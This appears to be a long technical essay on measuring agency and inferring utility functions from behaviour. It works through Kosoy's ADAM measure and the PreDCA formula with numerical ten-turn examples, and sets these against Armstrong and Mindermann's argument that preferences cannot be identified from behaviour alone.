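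ADAM uses the agent's own expected utility as the standard, so its first term is the difficulty of doing as well as the agent. The second term corrects for choosing a task that suits the agent. Hernández-Orallo doesn't need this correction because the tester sets the task.

An agent with a program of L bits can't solve a task of difficulty above L. If it did, its own program would be an acceptable solution of L bits, and the difficulty would be at most L. The same reasoning limits an agency score to K(π).

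Hernández-Orallo also tries a difficulty measure that counts every acceptable policy. He adds up 2 to the power −2L over all acceptable policies, where L is a policy's length in bits, then takes the negative base-2 logarithm and halves it. With only one acceptable policy of 50 bits, the result is 50. If we add 2²⁰ policies of 60 bits, it falls to 49.5, while the negative logarithm of the tail probability falls to 40. Doubling L in the exponent gives long policies so little weight that even if every policy of 50 bits or more were acceptable, the difficulty would still be about 24.5. His measure is therefore a compromise between using the tail probability and using only the simplest policy, and is closer to the second.

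### How often a random policy looks like an agent

For A′, we can show that a penalty of K(U, M) is large enough to stop random policies from scoring highly by luck, even though we choose the goal after seeing the behaviour.

For a goal and prior chosen in advance, we saw that a policy drawn from the baseline reaches t bits with probability at most 2^−t. To get an agency score of k from the pair U and M, the policy has to reach k + K(U, M) bits before the charge. The probability of this is at most

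2^−(k + K(U, M)) = 2^−k × 2^−K(U, M).

The policy scores at least k overall only if some pair gets it there. (If no single pair quite reaches k, we can use a slightly lower target and let it approach k.) The probability that at least one of many events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So we add up the bounds for all pairs:

Pr[A′(π) ≥ k] ≤ 2^−k × Σ 2^−K(U, M) ≤ 2^−k.

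The last step works because the weights of a simplicity prior sum to at most 1. Random policies therefore score at most 1.44 bits on average, as with a single fixed goal. Being able to choose among infinitely many goals and priors doesn't raise this bound, because the complexity penalties offset that freedom.

We can check the bound in the ten-turn example. The invented penalties are small enough that a string can still score well on the goals, but large enough that the weights add up to 0.5625. Only 24 of the 1,024 strings score at least 3 bits: 11 with at least nine right turns, 11 with at least nine left turns, and two that alternate perfectly. A random string therefore scores at least 3 bits with probability 2.3%, below the bound of 12.5%. Without a penalty, each of the 1,024 contrived utility functions would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving a random string 10 bits, and one of them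 would always do so.

The bound holds for any baseline, as long as we draw the random policies from the same baseline that we use in the score. With a simplicity prior as the baseline, we can also bound the scores of random policies from other sources. Suppose a 50-bit program turns coin flips into policies. If we build the baseline by feeding random bits to a universal machine, the machine runs this program with probability 2⁻⁵⁰ and then uses the remaining bits as the program's coin flips. So if a policy from the program has some property with probability q, a policy from the baseline has it with probability at least 2⁻⁵⁰ × q. A policy from the program therefore scores at least k bits with probability at most 2^(50−k), and the average score of such policies is at most about 51.4 bits.

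Kosoy conjectures that ADAM itself behaves in this way: for any computable process that produces random policies, the average of A is at most about the complexity of the process. A deterministic program can't produce a policy whose agency score is much higher than the program's length, since A is at most K(π). A short program that uses coin flips can easily produce enormously complex policies, but under the conjecture hardly any of that complexity counts as agency.

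The bound on A′ makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because A can be larger than A′ and we don't know by how much. The bound also doesn't cover A″, since a policy could reach a high average through many explanations that are each too weak to reach it alone. Kosoy made a similar conjecture about her first definition, but the green-light prior is a counterexample to it. A million coin flips nearly always give a sequence without a much shorter description, so they would nearly always score close to a million bits.

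### Short programs that optimise very well

So random policies should rarely get high scores. But a reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* doubts that good agents will get them, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be short.

The reader's example is a computable approximation of AIXI. Its program has three parts: a general search algorithm, a description of the goal and a number n that sets how thorough the search is. Suppose the algorithm takes 1,000 bits and the goal takes a million. We want n to be huge, and a huge number can have a short description. The Ackermann function, A(k, k), grows so quickly that its value at k = 4 has more digits than the observable universe has atoms. If n is the function's value at k = 16, specifying n adds only about 4 bits for k, because the function's code is already counted in the algorithm's 1,000 bits. The whole program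 is then 1,001,004 bits long and pursues its goal extremely thoroughly.

For simplicity, the reader keeps the prior fixed when bounding the agent's agency score. If the utility function that gives the agent its highest score takes at least 999,000 bits to describe, the score is at most 1,001,004 − 999,000 = 2,004 bits. If that utility function is simpler, giving its description to the same search algorithm with the same n produces a policy only 1,004 bits more complex than the utility function. If this policy serves the simpler goal at least as well as the agent does, the agent's score is at most 1,004 bits. The reader doesn't claim that this condition always holds, but thinks we could choose a goal for which it does, and that exceptions would be weird.

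So the agent scores about 2,000 bits at most, although its program is over a million bits long. Making the search more thorough hardly helps, because doubling k adds only one bit. The same problem affects much more modest goals, such as splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Trial division, which tries one divisor after another, has a short program and always succeeds if it has unlimited time. No agent can score more for this goal than the length of that program, however good its own method is.

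Computable policies can still have arbitrarily high scores. To get a high score, a policy has to do something that no short program could do even with unlimited time, so it needs a large store of information that no short program could work out. This is a strange requirement for agency, because we mostly admire chess players and engineers for finding, in a reasonable time, answers that exhaustive search would also find eventually.

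Kosoy replied that she was well aware of the problem, which is why she expects the version with unlimited computing to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that accounts for the computing required, such as her C. Ideally, she would base it on a simplicity prior designed for agents with limited resources, which is still a research problem.

With C, trial division no longer has low complexity, because it may have to try around 2⁵⁰⁰ divisors to factor a product of two 500-bit primes. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, this adds about 500 bits to its complexity. The goal's complexity stays low because checking an answer takes only one multiplication. An agent that can factor such numbers can now score well, unless another method is both short and fast. If such a method exists, the score falls again, even if nobody has discovered the method.

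Hernández-Orallo found a side effect of counting running time when he added its logarithm to his measure of difficulty. A task can then be very difficult even if a very short program solves it, because that program takes so long to run. The length of an agent's program therefore no longer limits the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. He suggests restoring a limit by capping the number of steps.

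The scores also depend on the penalties we set for using time and memory. Kosoy argues that raising these penalties can lower an agent's score by at most a constant, so an agent that is very smart under low penalties remains so under higher ones. The reverse doesn't hold, since the factoring agent loses its score if there is no penalty for time.

Penalizing computation doesn't weaken the bound on random policies. It can only raise the total penalty on each goal and prior above the length of its description, so the weights still add up to at most 1.

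## Inferring a utility function from measured intelligence

The goal that gives an agent its highest agency score is an obvious guess at what the agent wants. But other goals may come close, and anyone who plans to act on the guess needs to know how probable each one is. Kosoy proposed a formula for this in a talk on PreDCA, her plan for an AI that pursues its user's goals:

P(U) ∝ 2^(g(U) − K(U)).

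Here g(U) is the agent's intelligence score for the utility function U, and K(U) is the description complexity of U. The sign ∝ means we still have to rescale the weights to sum to 1. Since g is the negative logarithm of the tail probability p, we can also write the weight as 2^−K(U) / p(U). A utility function's weight doubles with each extra bit of intelligence and halves with each extra bit of description.

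Suppose Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a basket of sixteen items with nothing else red in it. There are 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 ways to take four items in order. If U rewards only Alice's exact sequence, she scores 15.4 bits. If U rewards taking red things, all 24 orders of the four red items do equally well, and she scores 10.8 bits. So the exact sequence is the more probable goal only if its description is less than 4.6 bits longer than that of "red things". Listing four particular items in order takes about 15 bits, so "red things" is the more probable goal if we can describe it in fewer than about 11 bits.

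### What PreDCA does with the formula

In PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), the AI builds a model of the universe, looks for its user in the model, and works out the user's goals from the user's behaviour. It has no channel for people to tell it what they want, because it might learn to tamper with one.

It starts by looking for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing if they had acted differently. The person who switched it on is a precursor, but so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. To narrow the list down, the AI prefers precursors that are causally close to it, such as someone at its keyboard over someone in the next room. It also requires an intelligence score in the human range. This second condition is meant to exclude hypotheses in which a superintelligence simulates the AI's whole world and takes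 the user's place. (It isn't obvious what the human range is in bits, since the score depends on the baseline and grows with the length of the task.)

The AI also has to decide which program the user is running, because infinitely many programs could have produced the same behaviour. PreDCA picks the one with the highest g(U) − K(U), the same quantity as in the exponent of the formula. In this form, the rule doesn't penalize the program's own complexity. Suppose we have seen nine right turns and want to guess the tenth. A program that turns right again scores 10 bits for right turns and one that turns left scores 6.5, so the rule picks the first, which seems reasonable. But the rule would also pick a program that copies a mediocre chess player's past games and then plays brilliantly over one that stays mediocre. The limit to human scores would exclude only the extreme cases.

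Once it has a program, the AI can use the formula to weigh the possible utility functions, then choose its own policy to serve them. The user here is the person as they were before the AI started, so the AI can't make its task easier by changing what the user wants. If the user's intelligence score is finite, Kosoy expects the utility function to be somewhat ambiguous, and suggests the AI could resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by avoiding risks.

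Since no program can compute K, the AI would have to estimate the weights and improve its estimates over time. PreDCA specifies what the AI should estimate, but not how.

Kosoy later renamed the plan Physicalist Superimitation. A group of trainee researchers who wanted to test it called the formula the "utiliscope" and the measure of agency the "agentometer". Kosoy replied that she was fairly optimistic that some formula of this kind is correct, but that this one was only her best guess after thinking about it briefly. She would trust it more if someone proved that it behaves sensibly, and she gave two examples of theorems to aim for. The first is that if an agent has a high intelligence score, we can infer its long-run goals almost unambiguously. The second is that if another agent infers and pursues those goals, and can observe more of the world, it eventually achieves them better than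 the first agent could alone.

### A comment from 2014

The idea of inferring goals from intelligence scores is older than PreDCA. In a 2014 forum discussion about how an AI could learn human values, one commenter defined a measure I(A, U) of how intelligent an agent A is if its goal is U. They suggested that A's utility function is the U that maximises the probability that I(A, U) > I(R, U), where R is a random agent.

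Kosoy almost certainly wrote the comment. The commenter used the name Squark. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Squark describes *Forecasting using incomplete models*, which appeared under Kosoy's name, as one of their papers.

The agent beats a random one with probability 1 − p, so this rule picks the goal with the lowest tail probability p and therefore the highest g. The rule doesn't penalize complexity, so no goal can score higher than a contrived utility function.

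Another commenter raised this objection, pointing out that we can explain any choice by a preference for making it in exactly those circumstances. The reply was that U applies to whole universes and not to single choices, so it isn't trivial to find a U that makes a given agent look highly intelligent. (In the ten-turn example it is trivial, because the string of turns is the whole universe.) The reply also included the concession that simple utility functions might need more weight, because otherwise we would be looking for a maximum in an infinite set, which may not have one.

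The first comment also suggested a "thermal ensemble" in place of a single best U. In physics, the probability that an object at a fixed temperature is in a given state falls exponentially with that state's energy. If we replace energy with negative intelligence, every utility function gets some probability, which rises exponentially with the agent's score. With g as the score and the right temperature, the weight is 2^g. Multiplying this by the simplicity weight 2^−K(U) gives the PreDCA formula.

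### Three goals for nine right turns

Suppose the agent in the ten-turn example goes RRRRRRRRRL and the baseline is uniform. We consider three utility functions, again with invented complexities: a constant function (1 bit), the number of right turns (4 bits, one more than before), and one that rewards this exact sequence (12 bits).

With constant utility, every string does as well as the agent, so p = 1 and the weight is 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. Eleven strings have at least nine right turns, so the weight of the right-turn goal is 1/16 × 1,024/11 = 5.82. Only the agent's own string satisfies the exact-sequence goal, so its weight is 1/4,096 × 1,024 = 0.25. Dividing each weight by their total, 6.57, gives the right-turn goal a probability of 89%, the constant utility function 8% and the exact sequence 4%.

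This looks like a sensible answer. The agent is probably trying to turn right, but it may have no goal, and there is a small chance that the left turn was deliberate.

### A p-value in place of a likelihood

The formula also looks like Bayes's rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability of the observed behaviour under that hypothesis. The factor 2^−K(U) is a simplicity prior over utility functions, so 1/p(U) would have to be the likelihood. The following test of whether 1/p(U) can be a likelihood is independent of Kosoy's work.

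An agent with constant utility has no reason to prefer one string to another, so we assume that it behaves like a random draw from the baseline and gives each string a probability of 1/1,024. For any other hypothesis, we divide the probability it gives to a string by 1/1,024 to get a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the string favours that hypothesis over constant utility. The average likelihood ratio over the baseline is always 1, because multiplying each ratio by 1/1,024 gives back the hypothesis's probability for that string, and these probabilities add up to 1.

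If 1/p is a likelihood ratio, it should pass the same test. It does for constant utility, where 1/p is always 1. For the exact-sequence goal, 1/p is 1,024 for one string and 1 for the other 1,023, so the average is 2.0. For the right-turn goal, the string with ten right turns contributes 1 to the average, the ten strings with nine contribute 10/11, the 45 strings with eight contribute 45/56, and so on, which gives an average of 4.76.

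The tail probability p is a p-value, as one of Yudkowsky's readers complained about optimization power, so 1/p isn't a likelihood ratio. A p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the result is a hundred times as likely under some other hypothesis, because that ratio depends on what the other hypothesis predicts.

For instance, the agent's goal might be to make as many right turns as possible, or to make at least nine, with any smaller number worthless. The same 11 strings do at least as well as our agent on both goals, so p is the same. If the two descriptions are equally long, the formula gives the goals equal probabilities. But the average of 1/p over the baseline is only 1.99 for "at least nine". Dividing 1/p by its average gives a proper likelihood ratio, which is 46.8 for "at least nine" and 19.6 for "as many as possible". The ratio is lower for "as many as possible" because that hypothesis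 assigns some of its probability to strings with five, six or seven right turns, so it is less strongly supported when the agent makes nine.

Another symptom is that 1/p is never less than 1, so no behaviour can count against a goal when we compare it with constant utility. Before we observe anything, the odds of the right-turn goal against constant utility are 1 to 8. If the agent then turns right on five of its ten turns, which is the average for a random policy, 1/p is 1.6 and the odds rise to 1 to 5. If it turns left all ten times, the odds stay at 1 to 8, even though this is about the worst an agent that wants to turn right could do.

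For the same reason, goals that the agent completely fails to achieve keep all their prior weight. There are 1,023 contrived utility functions that reward some other exact string. Our agent gets no utility under any of them, so p = 1 for each. At 12 bits each, their total weight is 0.25, the same as that of the one contrived utility function that fits. Including them all lowers the probability of the right-turn goal from 89% to 85%.

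### Dividing by the totals

To turn the formula into Bayes's rule, we can divide each 1/p by its average over the baseline. In the example with three goals, constant utility keeps its weight of 0.5, the weight of the right-turn goal falls from 5.82 to 5.82/4.76 = 1.22, and that of the exact sequence falls from 0.25 to 0.125. The probability of the right-turn goal falls from 89% to 66%, and constant utility now has a probability of 27%.

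The correction is larger for some other numbers of right turns. In each row of the table, the third goal is the agent's exact sequence.

| Right turns made | Probability of the right-turn goal, PreDCA formula | After division by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 96% |
| 9 | 89% | 66% |
| 8 | 60% | 28% |
| 7 | 33% | 11% |
| 5 | 12% | 3% |
| 0 | 8% | 2% |

The right-turn goal has a prior probability of 11%. In the last column, its probability stays at 11% after seven right turns and falls after five, as it should.

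After the division, the formula also implies how well an agent performs. An agent that wants right turns would make ten of them 21% of the time, nine 19%, and eight 17%. It would make five or fewer 17% of the time, and its average would be 7.6. That is poor performance for such an easy task. If we knew that agents with this goal nearly always succeed, nine right turns would be weaker evidence of the goal and ten would be stronger evidence.

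### How large can the correction be?

With N equally likely policies, there is a simple limit. Suppose first that no two policies have the same expected utility, and rank them from best to worst. The policy in place r has r policies at least as good as itself, including itself, so its tail probability is r/N and 1/p is N/r. The average of 1/p over all N policies is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

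Ties can only raise tail probabilities, which lowers 1/p, so this sum is the highest possible average. The lowest is 1, since 1/p is never less than 1.

For the 1,024 strings, the sum is 7.51. A utility function reaches this limit if it gives every string a different value, such as the binary number formed by its turns. So when comparing any two goals, the PreDCA formula and the corrected version can disagree by a factor of at most 7.51, or just under 3 bits.

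We can therefore regard the PreDCA formula as Bayes's rule with a slightly different prior, 2^−K(U) times the average of 1/p for that U instead of 2^−K(U) alone. In our example, this has the same effect as cutting the complexity of the right-turn goal from 4 bits to 1.75 and that of the exact sequence from 12 bits to 11. The altered prior favours goals that distinguish many levels of success over goals that the agent either achieves or doesn't.

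The sum grows slowly, roughly as the natural logarithm of N. The robot with ten forks and a lamp at each has 2 to the power 2,046 possible tables, and the sum for that many policies is about 1,419. The largest correction is then 10.5 bits, while scores can be as high as 2,046 bits. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about description complexities, which depend on the universal machine. If one goal leads by hundreds of bits, the correction does not change which goal ranks first.

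The choice of weights can matter when the probabilities are closer. Suppose an AI takes over the ten turns on behalf of our agent and must choose between repeating RRRRRRRRRL and changing the last turn to the right. We put each utility function on a scale from 0 to 1, so an extra right turn adds 0.1 to one function and departing from the exact sequence subtracts 1 from another. The constant utility function doesn't affect the choice. With the PreDCA weights, the change gains 5.82 × 0.1 = 0.58 and loses 0.25, so the AI turns right. With the corrected weights, it gains 0.122 and loses 0.125, so the AI repeats the left turn. The result also depends on the scales. If we had used the raw number of right turns, with each one worth 1, the AI would turn right in both cases. PreDCA needs a way to put the utility functions on a common scale, but Kosoy hasn't settled on one.

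### When the average is infinite

With infinitely many policies, the correction may have no limit. Suppose expected utility varies continuously over the baseline, as it might if each policy is a steering angle. Then a random policy's p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of all policies score between 0 and 1 bits, a quarter between 1 and 2, an eighth between 2 and 3, and so on. Each group is half as large as the one before, but its values of 1/p are twice as high, so every group adds the same amount, 0.69, to the average of 1/p. Since there are infinitely many groups, the average is infinite.

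If 1/p were a likelihood, an agent with a goal would be as likely to score between 1,000 and 1,001 bits as between 0 and 1. No probability distribution can be uniform over infinitely many intervals of equal length.

A higher temperature in the thermal ensemble would solve this. If we replace 2^g with 2^(βg), where β is between 0 and 1, the average in the continuous case is 1/(1 − β). This is 2 for β = 1/2 and 10 for β = 0.9, and it becomes infinite only when β reaches 1, the value in the PreDCA formula. With β = 1/2, we can use 1/(2√p) as a likelihood ratio. Statisticians call such a rule a calibrator. It converts a p-value into an e-value, which averages at most 1 if chance alone is at work, so we can treat it as the return on a bet against chance.

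However, this makes the evidence look much weaker. In a continuous task where the agent's tail probability is 11/1,024, the same as for nine right turns, the PreDCA formula multiplies the odds against constant utility by 93. With β = 1/2, the multiplier is 4.8. Even choosing β after seeing the result to maximize the multiplier raises it only to 7.6, at β = 0.78.

In the ten-turn example, the averages are finite for every β. With β = 1/2 and the exact averages, the right-turn goal has a probability of 42% and constant utility has 57%, so the most probable explanation is that the agent has no goal. Only our assumption about how skilled agents tend to be has changed, and we can't use g to determine which assumption is right.

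### Overfitting with a uniform baseline

A much larger error can come from the choice of baseline. A reader of a PreDCA summary on the forum LessWrong asked what would happen if the random policies were uniform over all action sequences. The reader suspected that once a person had taken more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the formula would assign them a utility function that equals 1 if they act exactly as a copy of that brain would and 0 otherwise.

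Another reader replied that the problem was even worse. Suppose each step offers N actions, and we build a contrived utility function by listing the actions the person took. The reader said each listed action adds one symbol to the description, and therefore 1 to K(U), but makes a random policy N times less likely to match the list. If so, whenever N is more than 2, we could raise the weight of the contrived utility function without limit by listing more actions.

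The count is wrong because K is measured in bits, not symbols. Naming one of N equally likely actions takes about log₂ N bits. With four actions, each action listed adds 2 bits, so the simplicity weight falls by a factor of 4 while 1/p rises by a factor of 4, and the two cancel out. In the ten-turn example, the exact sequence scores 10 bits and takes 12 to describe. With a thousand turns, it would score 1,000 and take about 1,002, so a longer list gains nothing.

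But the first reader's worry is correct, because the utility function can contain a program that produces the behaviour instead of a list of the actions. If that program has a fixed length, the function's description stays the same length however long the agent acts, while its score grows by log₂ N bits with every action.

Suppose a robot runs a 100-bit program that makes it turn right nine times out of ten, with the left turns at irregular moments. The contrived utility function contains the program and is 102 bits long. It gains 1 bit per turn, because the robot always does what its program specifies. The right-turn goal takes only 4 bits to describe, but it gains only about 0.53 bits per turn in the long run. After 100 turns, the right-turn goal scores 55.9 − 4 = 51.9 bits, and the contrived utility function scores 100 − 102 = −2. The contrived utility function overtakes the right-turn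 goal after a little over 200 turns. After 1,000 turns, it scores 898 bits against 531, which makes it about 2³⁶⁷ times as probable under the formula.

So with a uniform baseline, the more we watch, the more certain we become that every left turn was intentional. Dividing by the averages doesn't fix this, because it changes the odds by less than 10 bits over 1,000 turns. This also affects PreDCA's purpose, because a person's program includes their mistakes, and an AI that accepted the contrived utility function would help the person repeat them.

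### A simplicity prior over policies

The answer on the forum was to use a simplicity prior as the baseline, as Kosoy intends. An agent's score then can't be much higher than the complexity of its policy, so the robot can't score much more than 100 bits for any goal, however long it runs. The contrived utility function still takes 102 bits to specify, so its net score stays at about −2 and it can't overtake any other candidate.

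But the score for right turns also stops growing. "Always turn right" has a very short program, say 5 bits, and it makes more right turns than the robot does. This limits the robot's score for right turns to about 5 bits, and subtracting the goal's complexity leaves at most 5 − 4 = 1 bit. If it reaches that limit, the weights are 2 for right turns, 0.5 for constant utility and 0.25 for the contrived utility function. The right-turn goal then has a probability of 73%, and watching a million more turns wouldn't raise it.

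The forum reply offered a more optimistic argument, that a simple utility function would score almost as highly as the contrived one because only very complex policies could serve the simple goal better than the agent does. That premise is false for the robot, since a 5-bit policy does better, but true for an agent whose skill no short program can match. Suppose an agent has a 1,000-bit program and pursues a goal that takes 20 bits to specify, and that no policy shorter than 900 bits does as well and few longer ones do. The agent then scores close to 900 bits for this goal, or about 880 after subtracting the goal's 20 bits. The corresponding figure for the contrived utility function is still about −2, so the simple goal comes out far ahead.

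Kosoy's first theorem, about inferring the goals of agents with high scores, would apply to the second agent but not to the robot. If the baseline ignores computing time, the theorem would cover few agents, because short brute-force programs can match most skills. If the baseline penalizes long running times, more agents would score highly enough for us to identify their goals.

A simplicity baseline also affects the correction for the averages. If the best policy for a goal has a weight of 2^−k in the baseline, the average of 1/p for that goal is at most 1 + 0.69k. For k = 50, the limit is about 36, so the change to the prior is still fairly mild. But some goals have no best computable policy, only an endless series of better ones, and for these goals the average is infinite. Given any policy with tail probability t, we can find a better one with tail probability at most t/2. The policies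 that are at least as good as the first but worse than the second have a total weight of at least t/2, and 1/p is at least 1/t for each of them. They therefore add at least 1/2 to the average, and we can repeat this step forever.

Kosoy used these goals to show that computable agents can have arbitrarily high agency scores. The PreDCA formula still gives them definite probabilities for any one computable agent, because 1/p can't be much more than 2 to the power of the agent's complexity, so the weights have a finite sum. But we can no longer divide by the average to recover Bayes's rule. To get a likelihood for such a goal, we would have to say how skilled we expect an agent pursuing it to be.

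## Whether behaviour can single out one set of preferences

To infer a goal from behaviour, we have to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude that without such an assumption, even complete knowledge of a person's behaviour leaves every set of preferences possible, and that favouring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

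An agent can be divided into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants and gives a number from −1 to 1 for each action in each state. The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and reward function are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

The agent that goes RRRRRRRRRL in the ten-turn example could be any of the agents in this table. A mistake is a turn that earns less than the other turn would have.

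| Reward | Planner | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each right turn | Picks the better turn, except at the tenth fork | 1 |
| Always 0 | Makes these ten turns whatever the reward is | 0 |
| 1 for each turn that matches RRRRRRRRRL | Picks the better turn | 0 |
| −1 for each turn that matches RRRRRRRRRL | Picks the worse turn | 10 |
| −1 for each right turn | Picks the worse turn, except at the tenth fork | 9 |

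Most people would choose the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate pairs, and we can construct them for any policy. The last is the first pair with both parts reversed. Every reward function fits every policy, because we can combine it with a planner that ignores the reward and returns the policy we observed.

Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible state, and all five pairs still fit. This differs from the case where we have seen a perfectly rational agent in only a few environments and can learn more about its goal by watching it in others.

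This ambiguity can lead an AI meant to help someone to serve them badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for any policy the AI adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. Suppose the reward for each of the ten turns can be anything from −1 to 1 and depends only on that turn. If the AI always turns right and the person wanted left turns, it may get −10 instead of 10, a loss of 20. If it flips a coin at each fork, its average loss is never more than 10, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

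### Is the right answer also the simplest?

A simplicity prior usually helps when too many hypotheses fit the data, but here the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Such a prior favours the pair with the lowest description complexity, K(p, R). A short piece of code can compute the policy from any compatible pair by feeding the reward function to the planner, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Another short piece of code turns the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so none of them can be much more complex than the policy. Suppose the policy takes a million bits and each conversion adds at most 100. Every compatible pair then takes at least 999,900 bits and the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100, so the degenerate pairs are within 200 bits of the minimum.

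Reversing both parts of a pair also takes little code. A person's true reward function and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple, once we combine each with the right planner. (All of this assumes a programming language in which these conversions are short. Somebody could design a language that encodes the correct pair as a single 0.)

Armstrong and Mindermann show that adding running time to the complexity measure changes little, since a planner that ignores its input can run as fast as the policy. Penalizing only the reward function's complexity favours an agent with no preferences, while penalizing only the planner's complexity favours a reward function contrived to fit the policy. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex doesn't rule out degenerate pairs, because we could use one in half of the states and another in the rest.

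Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair, the one that matches human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong, is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. One of their arguments is that the intended pair contains a huge amount of information about biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to include the size of this mistake for every person and product. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, because in them either nothing is a mistake or everything is.

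They also argue that the choice of pair depends on who is judging. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers conflict with expected utility theory. Some change their minds after hearing an argument.

A critic on LessWrong replied that the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Each degenerate pair contains a program for the policy. If the shortest such program works by computing what the intended planner does with the intended reward, then each degenerate pair contains the intended pair and is slightly longer. The critic added that the original argument would also imply that physicists cannot separate the laws of nature from the initial conditions, because they could always say that the universe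 began empty and that its only law is a complete list of what happens next.

Armstrong answered that physicists mainly want predictions, which both versions give, but that to help someone, an AI needs the reward function itself. He compared the intended pair to a compressed file that unpacks into two images, the behaviour and the biases. That file must be longer than one containing only the behaviour, unless we can easily work out the biases from the behaviour. He granted that this might be possible, but counted the long failure to find a simple method as evidence against it.

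Two pairs of planner and reward can have comparable complexity and still differ greatly in probability. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 100 bits simpler than another is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. If the critic's hypothesis is true, the intended pair could be far more probable than its rivals. But the critic also doubted the hypothesis, suspecting that the simplest description of a brain won't divide neatly into a planner and a reward.

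Another commenter suggested using people's statements as evidence, such as "if I were more rational, I would be exercising now". Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour. To learn anything about preferences from a statement, we have to assume that the speaker is sincere and knows what they want, and we can't infer that from the policy.

### Kosoy drops the arbitrary planner

Kosoy agrees that contrived explanations exist, but she rejects the premise that the best interpretation is the pair with the shortest total description. She instead scores agency by comparing the complexity of the goal and prior with that of the simplest policy that does as well as the agent.

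Suppose a person's goal and prior take 10,000 bits to describe, and no policy shorter than a million bits serves the goal as well as the person does. Attributing that goal and prior to the person scores 990,000 bits. A constant utility function and the contrived one each score about 0 at best. Attributing the exact opposite goal scores about −10,000, because doing nothing probably serves that goal better than the person does.

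So the reversed goal, which description length alone couldn't exclude, comes last. This works because Kosoy doesn't allow every possible planner, but assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, in the sense that simple policies don't do as well. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning one about rewards or planners that we can't derive from observations, so their theorem is consistent with Kosoy's measure. They think people must share such assumptions, since we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational.

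The disagreement is about which assumptions are safe. Armstrong and Mindermann reject the common assumption that people act optimally apart from random noise, because human mistakes are systematic. Kosoy's assumption is weaker because it allows systematic mistakes. A chess player with a lifelong blind spot for knights can still play much better than any short program. However, the assumption fails if a short program would serve a person's goals better than the person does, and there may be many such programs if computing time is unlimited.

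A participant in the discussion of *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* is less worried about reversed preferences. We can represent temperature with numbers that rise or fall as things get hotter, and a simplicity prior may not favour either scale. Temperature is real whichever scale we use, and so are preferences, whichever function we use to describe them. But we can tell which end of a temperature scale is hot because heat flows from hot things to cold ones. We need a similar test for preferences, and Kosoy's assumption that the agent does better than simple policies provides one.

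### When two utility functions count as the same

If high scores reveal an agent's preferences, any two goals for which it scores highly should agree in some sense. Suppose an agent scores highly enough for its true goal and prior, and equally highly for a second goal and prior. Kosoy's first conjecture of this kind was, roughly, that a policy that is optimal for the second pair would be almost optimal for the first.

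A reader objected that this doesn't let us infer the agent's utility function, because two different functions could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that the aim is to produce behaviour that serves the function, not necessarily to identify it. If the agent is already optimal, we can copy it. The interesting case is an agent that does as well as possible with limited computing power, when we want to do better with more. She also said she thought her formal statement was false, though another version might work.

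Her 2023 research agenda has a more precise conjecture about ideal agents. It fixes the prior in advance and considers a policy that is optimal for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂. The conjecture is that U₁ and U₂ must be locally equivalent. Around every infinite history x, there must be a neighbourhood in which

U₁(y) = α U₂(y) + β

for some positive α and some β. A neighbourhood here consists of all histories that share a long enough beginning with x. So if we fix enough of the past, the two functions agree about everything that can still happen, apart from the zero and unit of the scale. But α and β can be different for different pasts.

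For example, let U₁ be a sum over right turns, worth 1/2 at the first fork, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Let U₂ be the same except that the first right turn is worth 1/8. Once the first turn is over, the functions differ only by a constant, so they are locally equivalent. Kosoy allows for differences like this because a small change to a few rewards may not affect the best policy. (The condition means nothing for the ten-turn example. With only ten turns, we can fix the whole history, and then any two utility functions are locally equivalent.)

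One reader asked about squaring a utility function with values between 0 and 1, which does not move its maximum. Kosoy replied that squaring changes expected values, so the agent may choose differently between gambles, as the walker with the umbrella did when her utilities changed but kept their order.

The reader also asked what would happen in Go if we lowered the utility of some strange position from −1 to −1.01. If the best player never reaches that position, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture and gave a counterexample. Suppose the ideal agent's first action is to turn left. Let U₂ equal U₁ for every history that starts with a left turn and 0 for every history that starts with a right turn. Utilities in this example are never negative, so the change cannot make turning right more attractive, and the agent's policy is still optimal.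 But after a right turn, U₂ is constant, while U₁ may still be higher for some futures than for others.

Kosoy suggested four possible repairs:

- Let utility depend only on what the agent observes, not on its actions.
- Use rewards that depend only on how the environment would respond to future actions.
- Compare the two functions only on histories that the agent's policy could produce.
- Require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

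She noted that the third might be too weak for an AI that has to improve on the agent, since the AI may take actions the agent never took. She also didn't know how to extend the fourth to agents with finite scores.

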